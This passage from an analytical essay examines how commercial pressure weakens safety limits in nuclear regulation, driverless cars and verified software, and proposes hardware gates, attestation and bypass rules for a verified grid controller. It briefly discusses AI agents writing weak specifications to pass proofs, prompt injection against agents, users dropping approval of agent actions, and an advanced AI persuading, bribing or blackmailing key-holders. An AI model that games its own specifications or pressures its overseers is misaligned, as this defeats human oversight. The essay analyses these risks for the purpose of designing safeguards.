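The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had accepted the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected this criticism of the agency's motives. The inspector general also found that the NRC had come to demand near-certain proof of danger before closing a plant, although the legal standard is reasonable assurance of safety. Thiokol's managers had faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch.

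FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. So the NRC was relying on misleading information as well as making allowances for the company. The delay lasted less than seven weeks, and the acid had been corroding the metal for years. Most of the danger had therefore built up before the NRC agreed to wait, though the NRC could not have known that at the time.

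### American nuclear rules in 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025. In one, he told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider how it limits radiation. The stated goal was to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Three weeks later, Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

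Demand from AI was one of the stated reasons for loosening the rules. The order on the NRC lists AI, quantum computing and traditional manufacturing among the industries that nuclear energy could power, and also cites dependence on geopolitical rivals. A companion order directed the Energy Department to designate AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities where appropriate, and to power them with advanced reactors. But the campaign for looser rules is older than the AI boom. Petitioners asked the NRC to change its radiation model in 2015. AI seems mainly to have added urgency and money, and Amazon and Google have both backed companies that develop small reactors.

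The Energy Department can authorise some experimental reactors without an NRC licence, and Trump wanted three running by 4 July 2026. In January 2026, NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors and shared the new versions with reactor companies but not the public. By NPR's count, the department had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. It had also loosened groundwater protections and raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an accident investigation. The department said the changes would help innovation without harming safety. Trump's orders to deregulate were public, but voters cannot object to rule changes they haven't seen. The department also promotes nuclear power, and Congress had tried to separate promotion from regulation by creating the NRC in 1974.

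The scientific dispute is about very small doses. Regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. A year of exposure at the NRC's public limit of 1 millisievert a year adds a 5 in 100,000 risk of fatal cancer, based on a commonly used estimate of 5 per cent extra risk per sievert. Americans receive about three times that dose each year from natural sources. Operators must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the limit.

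Reformers argue that nobody has reliably shown harm at such doses. They add that a duty to do whatever is reasonable has no natural end, because a plant that becomes cheaper to run can afford still more precautions. Excessive caution may also lead to deaths if it keeps coal plants open. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03. In the margin model, a regulator in doubt should lean towards refusing to loosen a limit, but only because strictness in that model does the public little harm. That reason does not hold when the alternative is coal, because strictness then harms outsiders too.

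Critics reply that the evidence for a safe threshold is weak. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with radiation dose, and that the effect per unit of dose was no smaller at low doses. The NRC rejected the 2015 petitions in 2021. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has warned that weaker independent oversight makes a serious accident more likely.

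The reformers' best evidence concerns routine radiation doses, and it does not justify cutting rules on security, engineering or accident investigation. The process was also poor, because Trump's executive order declared that the no-threshold model lacked a sound scientific basis before telling the NRC to reconsider it. By contrast, the FAA first set the engine reliability it required for twin-engine flights, then extended the limit on those flights when the engines met it.

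### Strategic necessity and military AI

A government can also justify looser limits by pointing to a rival. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some AI safety organisations are using a supposed arms race with China to win acceptance for military systems that would fail traditional safety standards.

They contrast this with the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found modern risk analysis while the United States was in a real nuclear arms race. He suggested that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the everyday risks people already accept, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate the risk and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

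According to Khlaaf and West, governments have never agreed on such a threshold for AI, so developers have in effect chosen their own. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The standard it has to meet may be numerical. At the strictest of four commonly used levels, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers now use the term for claims such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining those words or giving a probability. Officials who see the term may assume that the traditional engineering standard still applies.

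Their paper makes an argument about institutions and does not measure how much risk has increased. It also relies on doubts about whether AI is useful to armed forces at all, and those doubts look weaker as the systems improve. Its main point still holds, because somebody must decide how often even a more capable system may fail. Necessity could also justify accepting more risk if a delay really would leave a country exposed, just as society's best margin shrinks when grid capacity becomes more valuable. But outsiders can rarely check a claim about a rival's secret programme, and the companies making the claim often sell the systems.

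Khlaaf and West note that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones. The companion order on data centres shows one way this could happen, because it brings defence needs into decisions about electricity supply. If a data centre counts as a defence facility, the company that powers it can ask for a smaller margin on national security grounds.

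## What has happened so far in verified and AI-run systems?

NASA's managers, JPMorgan's traders and Boeing's engineers worked with limits that had no formal proof. Direct evidence that economic pressure weakens formal guarantees would be a case where an operator, to earn more, loosened the guarantee on a verified AI controller in commercial use on infrastructure. Each of the following cases lacks at least one of those features.

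| Case | Formal proof | AI in control | What loosened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris metro line 14 | Yes | No | Nothing reported | None |
| Verified distributed systems | Yes | No | Nothing, but the proofs had accidental gaps | None |
| Uber's test cars | None known | Yes | Emergency braking off, second operator removed | Technical conflicts, false alarms, more test cars |
| Waymo's robotaxis | None known | Yes | More assertive driving | Growth in San Francisco, smoother traffic |
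| AI coding agents | No | Yes | Users stop approving each action | Growing trust |

Verified AI controllers are not widely used on infrastructure, so operators have had little opportunity to relax the formal guarantees on one. The lack of a direct example is therefore weak evidence about what they would do.

### Paris metro line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 as the first fully automated driverless line in Paris, according to Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of Line 14 in Paris*. Its engineers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, refining an abstract specification into a program in steps and proving that each new version still met the specification. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007) reports 110,000 lines of B models, from which the engineers generated 86,000 lines of code. After the proofs, neither testing nor almost nine years of service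 revealed a bug, and in 2007 the software was still version 1.0.

These figures come from the maker of the proof tool, which has an interest in the method's reputation. The proofs were also limited because one required property was that the train positions computed by the software match the trains' real positions, which nobody can prove without assumptions about the sensors.

The line had already grown beyond its original seven stations in 2003, so the extension presumably changed the data describing the track but not the program. This is a sensible way to build verified software, but it means somebody could loosen the guarantee by entering a wrong speed limit or gradient while the program stayed at version 1.0. After a later extension, CLEARSY, the company behind the tool, wrote in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* that the software first developed in B continued to keep the line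 safe.

Twenty-five years without a failure on a single line would, by itself, be compatible with a yearly failure rate as high as 11 per cent, so most of the confidence in line 14 has to come from the proofs and the engineers' knowledge of trains.

The guarantee may have stayed in force partly because RATP, the public company that runs the metro, wanted strict verification from the start and paid for outside checks. CLEARSY says that its tool would not exist without RATP's demand for it. When RATP automated line 1 with software that Siemens had developed in the same way, it hired CLEARSY to analyse the safety-critical part, so Siemens was not the only one checking its work. CLEARSY's *Analysis of the safety critical software of the PARIS CBTC line 1* describes this check.

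RATP probably also had little to gain from relaxing its guarantees. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, traces automatic train control to the need for more transport capacity, so the verified system was a way to carry more passengers. Once it was running, the time trains spend in stations would have limited how many could run, so slightly shortening the braking distance would not have added many trains. A grid operator that finds a profitable schedule just outside its limits has a much stronger reason to relax them.

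The world model was also unusually stable, because a metro tunnel has no other drivers and trains brake in much the same way from year to year. Line 14 shows that a formal guarantee can last for decades on working infrastructure, but its operator did not stand to earn a lot by weakening the guarantee.

### Where verified software failed

Verified software can also give less protection than its certificate suggests because of ordinary mistakes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers and must keep them consistent when messages are lost or a machine crashes. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the study still found 16 bugs.

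"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified programs to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. The researchers searched for more than eight months for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none. Protocol bugs are common even in mature unverified systems, so the proofs had been effective.

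One of the systems, Chapar, used algorithms that assume a reliable network. But its code sent updates between servers by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive twice and overwrite a newer one. A grid dispatcher would have a similar fault if its proof assumed that every command reached the intended power station.

The most alarming bug was in the tools for another system, IronFleet. When the program that searched for proofs crashed, the build tool read only the first message in the output, missed the one about the crash, and reported that verification had succeeded. It would do this for any program, even one containing a false assertion. The prover had crashed because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that verifiers report an error whenever anything unusual happens.

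The specification bugs are more directly relevant to relaxing guarantees. IronFleet's program carried out each request only once, even if the request arrived twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues removed the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the protection part of the property they were proving, and they added a comment to the code saying so. A company that wanted a faster program could have made the same change without losing the program's verified status.

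The other specification bug was a human-written check in one of Chapar's example programs that could never fail, because it only repeated a condition the program had already tested. AI systems can make similar mistakes, as GPT-4 did when it wrote the specification that accepted an empty list, but that example does not show how often this happens. The risk presumably grows when one agent writes both the specification and the proof, since a specification that requires nothing is the easiest to satisfy.

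To find weak specifications, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program at random and checks whether it still passes verification. On three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to remove the protection against duplicates and still pass. A regulator could try the same on a power grid, for example by deleting the dispatcher's response to a storm and checking whether the certificate still held. This could reveal omissions that checking against a library of past blackouts would miss.

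Nobody relaxed the guarantees in these systems for financial reasons, and three prototypes are a small sample. But the bugs suggest that an operator's changes would be hardest to notice in the assumptions and connecting code around the proof.

### Uber's disabled brakes

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking system, which would have made a natural backup controller. Uber had arranged for the braking system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

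Uber and Volvo told the investigators that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Shortly after the crash, Uber had given a different reason, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). The conflict was real, but Uber could have solved it earlier. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on braking priorities, and both systems ran together.

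Volvo simulated the crash with its braking switched on and varied how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed.

Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her tracked movement each time the label changed. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing like this, so the company had the evidence to correct its model.

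The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, delayed emergency braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Braking at the software's limit as soon as it recognised the emergency would have cut that to about 17 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

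With both kinds of emergency braking restricted, the car depended on the person behind the wheel. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person, a change it told investigators let it increase the number of test vehicles. The operator in Tempe looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

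Uber's change from two operators to one is better evidence of economic pressure than its decision to disable the brakes. Uber connected the first with running more cars, but gave technical reasons for the second. It was not selling rides in these cars, so any pressure came from wanting to develop the technology quickly. Each decision also made the remaining safeguards more important.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

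Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo sells rides in driverless cars. For years the cars were extremely cautious, but *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that they have become more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and that this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

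Ludwick's remark is unusually direct evidence that a company relaxed an AI system's behaviour in order to grow. His other reason was that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A Waymo car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get past, as most human drivers would. Intel gave a similar reason for not making the safe-distance formula too defensive. But Bindley also reports an illegal U-turn in front of police officers, as well as claims of rolling stops, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

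In the same period, Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo explained in a filing to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that its cars had been stopping, then driving on to clear the road when their software determined that they might be in the bus's way (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars already had a feature to avoid obstructing buses, and Waymo traced the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how they predicted what other road users would do.

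Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December, after a review that covered how often human drivers pass school buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed the fix was sufficient.

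The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software had stopped the car correctly, and the assistant mistakenly overrode it. An operator that lets people override a verified controller needs to check those people as well as the software.

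In November 2026 the regulator opened an investigation into whether Waymo's fix had worked. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of those months.

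Waymo attributes its cars' driving past school buses to a prediction error, and nothing published so far connects that error to the company's effort to make the cars more assertive. The feature behind the fault was meant to make the cars give way to buses. Waymo did release the faulty software widely in September 2025, when witnesses were also noticing bolder driving, and both changes made the cars less willing to wait. But the school-bus case is better evidence that an update can unintentionally break a safety behaviour, and that a company may declare a problem fixed too early.

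Waymo has also tightened its limits when it found faults. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it restricted their operation in bad weather by April 2026 while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). It restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones there, according to another NHTSA notice. Both restrictions presumably meant fewer rides.

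### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have a good crash record. If assertive driving had made them much more dangerous, the effect should eventually appear in that record. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published a study covering roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

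The reductions varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, where Waymo said it needed assertive cars. San Francisco's busy streets could also explain the gap, so these figures do not show that assertiveness caused crashes there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

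Waymo's own figures, which cover more driving, show 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles by September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer serious crashes in late 2025, after about 100 million miles, and 95 per cent fewer in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). If Waymo defined both figures in the same way, they imply a reduction of about 97 per cent over the last 171 million miles. New cities and easier roads might account for some of that improvement, but there is no sign of a general decline in safety.

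A fleet of cars can have a low crash rate and still keep repeating a specific fault. Passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a collision, so a car could do it repeatedly without affecting the average crash rate, even though it might eventually hit a child. Waymo's evidence supports some loosening of its driving style, but its school-bus record shows why a regulator should also track breaches of particular rules. A regulator should do the same for a power grid, because an operator could report fewer outages overall while its controller repeatedly overloaded one line.

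### Approval habits with AI agents

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code, provide evidence about how people supervise a system that usually works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can let it approve actions automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other agents built on Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Among users with 750 or more sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

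Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. They seem to have moved from checking every action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be better supervision, because a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands will probably stop reading them. But some increase in interruptions was to be expected, since a user who approves everything automatically can only stop a bad action by interrupting.

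The comparison uses different people at each level of experience, so it may exaggerate how much any one person changes. Users who trusted the agent from the start may simply have used it more. Anthropic describes "a steady accumulation of trust" and suggests that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. If so, much of the change is justified learning. But Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer tasks.

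Interrupting an AI works well when it is editing code, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. It would work less well on a power grid, where an overload can spread before anyone reacts. An operator that replaced advance checks with human monitoring would be relying on people to step in, as Uber did in Tempe, and they might do so too late.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay security researcher Johann Rehberger published on his blog, Embrace The Red, in December 2025, applies Vaughan's theory to companies that build AI agents. He argues that they increasingly let unreliable model outputs trigger consequential actions, and drop human oversight because nothing went wrong last time. Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, quotes his warning that organisations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

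Rehberger is mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or email. His essay argues by analogy and does not measure how far companies have lowered their standards. Neither the essay nor Anthropic's study concerns a formal guarantee. A coding agent's approval prompt depends on the user's judgement, and Anthropic lets the user turn it off.

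An attacker targeting infrastructure, unlike the cold weather that damaged the shuttle's O-rings, can choose when to strike and has a reason to wait until an agent controls something valuable. A period without incidents while agents handle minor tasks is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a run of successful shuttle flights. A grid operator that removed checks on the basis of such a period would also make the grid a more attractive target.

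## Can the check be made hard to switch off?

A programmer can turn off a coding agent's approval prompts with one setting. A grid operator could disable its verifier almost as easily if the verifier were a program running beside the controller. Engineers can make this harder by building the check into the equipment and ensuring that nobody can change it alone or in secret. But a check that nobody can switch off is dangerous when the model it relies on is wrong, so a workable design also needs a controlled way to bypass it.

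### Equipment that checks before it acts

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose putting the check in secure hardware that controls the physical device. The hardware compares each command with a formal specification, and the device acts only if the command passes. Compliance then doesn't depend on whether people fear a court. On a grid, this hardware could sit in the control unit of every power station, large battery and major switch.

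A gate would stop an operator from approving plans by default when a check times out, because the equipment would not carry out a plan without a certificate. It would not affect equipment without a gate, so a company could still avoid the check by installing 2,000 small batteries if the rules exempted them.

Each gate could check the proof itself, or check only for a digital signature from a central verifier. The second design is simpler, but anyone who stole the signing key could authorise any command.

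Somebody with access to the building could also rewire the equipment. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the gate's cryptographic keys. They warn that an attacker could then disable a power station just by tampering with its gate. Dalrymple and colleagues add that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. False sensor readings could also fool a gate, so it would need to compare several independent sensors.

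People can also defeat a lock by using it carelessly. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a claim that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. The US Air Force has denied this. Even if the claim is false, an operator that found its gates inconvenient could weaken them in a similar way.

### Safe defaults and expiry dates

A gate that only blocked commands would be dangerous on a grid, which needs new instructions every few minutes. When a check fails or times out, control has to pass to the backup controller. The gate should also contain the rule for making that switch, or the operator could change the rule with a setting.

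The backup also has to work for a long time, because an attacker who could make checks fail would try to keep the grid on it for days. A schedule that is safe at noon may fail when demand rises in the evening.

Certificates that expire protect against a different failure, in which a controller keeps running after people have lost confidence in it. When a certificate expires, the operator has to show that the controller should keep running, so a regulator with doubts doesn't have to build a case for switching it off. This keeps the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as Thiokol's managers should have done. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a short certificate period also makes verification easier, because the proof has to cover less time.

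Tegmark and Omohundro suggest enforcing the date with a clock in the hardware. In another version, a regulator issues digital tokens that expire quickly, and the equipment needs a steady supply of them to keep operating. The regulator can then shut the system down by withholding new tokens. This gives the regulator a great deal of power over a grid, and anyone who hacked the token service would have the same power.

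A shorter renewal period makes the grid switch to its backup more often. Suppose one renewal in a thousand fails for some trivial reason, such as a lost connection, and the grid then runs on its backup until the next renewal. The grid spends about nine hours a year on the backup on average, however long the period is. But it switches to the backup only once in nearly three years with daily renewal, compared with about 105 times a year with renewal every five minutes, and each switch disturbs the grid. Starting each renewal early enough to retry would avoid most of these failures.

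An expiry date achieves little if the operator renews the certificate each day without comparing the model with new measurements. The gate should therefore require a recent comparison as well as a proof.

### Showing which version is running

A regulator also needs to know that the operator is running the software that engineers verified. In remote attestation, a security chip calculates a hash of the software as it starts. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs the hash with a key that is supposed to never leave the chip, and the regulator compares the hash with that of the approved version. If the hash also covers the specification and the world model, an engineer cannot secretly change a number in either.

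Attestation does not show that the approved files are correct, and the chips have flaws. Researchers have extracted signing keys from Intel's SGX, one of the products Tegmark and Omohundro cite as building blocks. There is also a gap between the mathematical object in a proof and the program on the machine. In ARIA's original thesis, Dalrymple treated closing that gap for neural networks as a stretch goal. Ammann writes that work on confidential computing and supply-chain security is relevant to the problem but needs further adaptation.

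A public, append-only record would show how the approved version has changed over time. Each entry would contain a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry would create a mismatch that people with copies will notice. A regulator could then compare any new specification with all its predecessors. But grid models contain details that would help a saboteur, so the operator could publish only the hashes and give the full text to the regulator. The public would then learn that a change had happened but not what it was. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which could let outsiders check a certificate without seeing the sensitive data behind it.

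The record documents changes but does not stop them. To do that, Tegmark and Omohundro propose using secure hardware to enforce rules about how people may change other rules, for example by voting. They worry that if a small group of people has too much power, an advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. The shuttle programme had a more ordinary version of this weakness, because Lawrence Mulloy could waive the launch constraint he had imposed.

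Suppose five people hold keys. Each has a 20 per cent chance of approving a bad change and a 90 per cent chance of being available when the operator needs an urgent change, and these events are all independent.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a bad change passes | Chance that enough people are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

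Three of five looks like a good compromise, but only if the key-holders judge independently. If all five rely on the same analysis from the operator, a misleading one could persuade them all. The chance of a bad change would then be close to 20 per cent under any of these rules. NASA's senior reviewers had this problem with the O-rings.

### One change, from request to activation

The operator in the earlier example wanted to lower the largest surge in its world model from 100 megawatts to 50 after a run of quiet days, so that it could load a line to 950 megawatts instead of 900. It would have a better reason if the steelworks that caused the large surges had closed.

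The operator first enters the request in the record, with the old and new values, the reason and the evidence. Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, already follow a similar procedure. IEC (2003), the international body for electrical standards, set it out in the first edition of its standard 61511, which has since been replaced. Plants had to analyse how any change to a safety system would affect safety. If the change would affect safety, they had to go back to the earliest design stage it touched. They also had to record every approval and test whether the change had affected parts they had not meant to change. For the grid, this would mean listing the schedules that the new model allows and the old one did not, and testing them against past blackouts.

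The key-holders then review the request. One of them should check that the steelworks has closed for good and that nothing similar is about to open, because no later step covers this. If three approve, they sign the hash of that exact version. The verifier produces a new certificate that cites the hash and expires after a day, and the gates begin to accept schedules of up to 950 megawatts on the line. Attestation shows the regulator that the dispatcher has loaded the approved model.

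The monitor now checks for surges above 50 megawatts. If it records one, it withdraws the certificate, and the grid returns to the old model, which the operator has kept ready. This needs no new signatures because the key-holders agreed to it in advance.

If an engineer tried to skip the review by editing the number on the live machine, the hash would change and the gates would reject the resulting certificates. Wiring around a gate would leave no trace in the record, so inspectors would have to compare the power that flowed with the commands the gates had accepted.

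### When the verified action is the dangerous one

Any of these locks can cause harm if the world model is wrong. Suppose a storm damages a line, but a faulty sensor still reports it as healthy. An engineer can see that the neighbouring lines are about to overload and wants to disconnect a district to save the rest of the grid. The model shows no overload, so the gate rejects the disconnection as a needless outage. The backup controller may rest on weaker assumptions, but it will make the same mistake if it uses the same sensor.

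Boeing's MCAS software had no formal proof, but it shows why an override is useful. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft cut power to the stabiliser. If they had been unable to do so, the aircraft would probably have crashed that day.

People also override safety systems that are working correctly. Suppose a verifier rejects 1,000 commands, and in 20 cases the rejection is dangerous. The engineers correctly override 18 of those 20, but they also wrongly override 49 of the other 980, or 5 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of their overrides would be mistakes, even though they judged each type of case correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. The override would still be worth having if the 18 good decisions prevented blackouts and most of the 49 bad ones did little harm. The design should therefore limit the damage a mistaken override can do.

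### Bypasses in process plants

Process plants have decades of experience with this problem. Many have a safety instrumented system, which uses sensors, logic and valves separate from the normal controls to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. Staff sometimes have to bypass part of it to start the plant, test a sensor or replace a faulty one. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats standard 61511 as good practice for managing such systems, according to its *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*.

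Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the main requirements from the second edition. Designers must minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present and protect the bypass switches, for example with key locks or passwords. A plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazards analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know how long the bypass may last and what to do before removing it. The standard suggests, but does not require, that plants consider enforcing time limits and limiting the number of bypasses active at once.

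Plants also keep records of bypasses. Many use a bypass permit, which requires a hazard review and an authorised person's approval, according to *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The bulletin advises staff to note every bypass in the unit's logbook and discuss it when shifts change. Schneider Electric, Elliott's employer, sells software that records who applied each bypass and when. The software can also stop an operator from removing a bypass when doing so would shut the plant down.

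Rules like these can still fail. In August 2017 a furnace tube burst at the Esso refinery in Rotterdam, and more than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid escaped and burned. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of service for about a year. An interlock should have cut off the burners when flow through the furnace stopped. AIChE explains that the company had recognised the danger years earlier and programmed a timer that ended any bypass after five minutes of low flow. But it left in place the old manual switches, which had no timer. Operators thought five minutes was too short and routinely used the old switches without following the bypass procedure. After the fire, technical staff studied the timer and concluded five minutes was enough.

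The company had made one route safe but left an easier one open. It had also failed to convince operators that the limit was reasonable, or to find out why they disagreed. It later changed its untimed switches to require a supervisor's key.

Safety engineers disagree about when a bypass is acceptable. AIChE accepts that some plants need one for start-up and recommends putting a timer on it. IChemE, the British institution for chemical engineers, concluded from the Rotterdam fire that staff should remove critical trips only for maintenance or testing, "regardless of inconvenience". This stricter rule is safer if designers have provided another way to start the plant. Otherwise it will probably lead to the kind of secret bypassing that the German surveys of machine guards found.

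Emergency equipment can also become a tool for routine work. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) lists accidents that involved bypassed safeguards, including a 2004 explosion that killed five workers at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illinois. A worker had apparently gone to the wrong reactor, and when its drain valve would not open, he forced it open with an air hose meant for emergencies. The document cites weak control over who could use the bypass and a slow response to earlier audits and near misses.

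### An override for a verified grid

A grid operator could adopt most of the process-plant rules. In an emergency, one authorised engineer should be able to override a gate at once, because the grid could fail while the engineer waited for a second signature. The override would end after perhaps 15 minutes unless somebody outside the control room agreed to extend it. Every screen would show that the override was active, and the gate would automatically log it in the change record.

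The compensating measure could limit what the override permits, for example by requiring the operator to keep every line below 80 per cent of its rating. Engineers could still disconnect a district or split the network, but traders would gain nothing from an override when prices were high. A few emergencies, such as keeping a hospital supplied, would call for a brief overload, and those could require the second person from the start.

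An override should suspend the check without altering it. Under the second edition of 61511, the operators' screen must not allow changes to the safety program. A grid operator should keep the same separation, because otherwise a temporary override could permanently change the check.

Reviewing overrides afterwards is just as important. IEC's first edition required plants to analyse every discrepancy between how a safety system should behave and how it did. If an engineer was right to override a verifier, the world model is wrong somewhere, and every certificate that relies on the faulty part should lapse until somebody corrects it. If the engineer was wrong, the operator has a training or incentive problem. A rising number of overrides would be an early warning of either.

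### A lock on the wrong specification

Technical locks protect whatever specification the key-holders have approved, however weak it is. An internal group at JPMorgan approved a model that halved the bank's measured risk, so the bank did not need to evade its risk limit. A signed and attested record would not have prevented this change, because every check would have passed. Locks also give operators who cannot get around the specification more reason to influence whoever writes it.

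A lock can also preserve an early mistake. The fixed line rating that was unsafe at 45°C would have been harder to correct if lowering it had needed three signatures. The rules should therefore let one key-holder tighten a limit but require three to loosen it. With formal methods, a computer can often check whether a change tightens or loosens the guarantee. An edit never loosens the guarantee if it only adds conditions to the specification, lowers the permitted probability of failure or widens the ranges in the world model.

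Tightening a limit is not always safe. A stricter limit on one quantity can push another towards a dangerous level, much as measures against oscillations raised the voltage in Spain. It can also leave the dispatcher with no acceptable schedule and force a switch to the backup. When a single key-holder tightens a limit, the change should therefore lapse after a few days unless others confirm it.

### The cost of falling back

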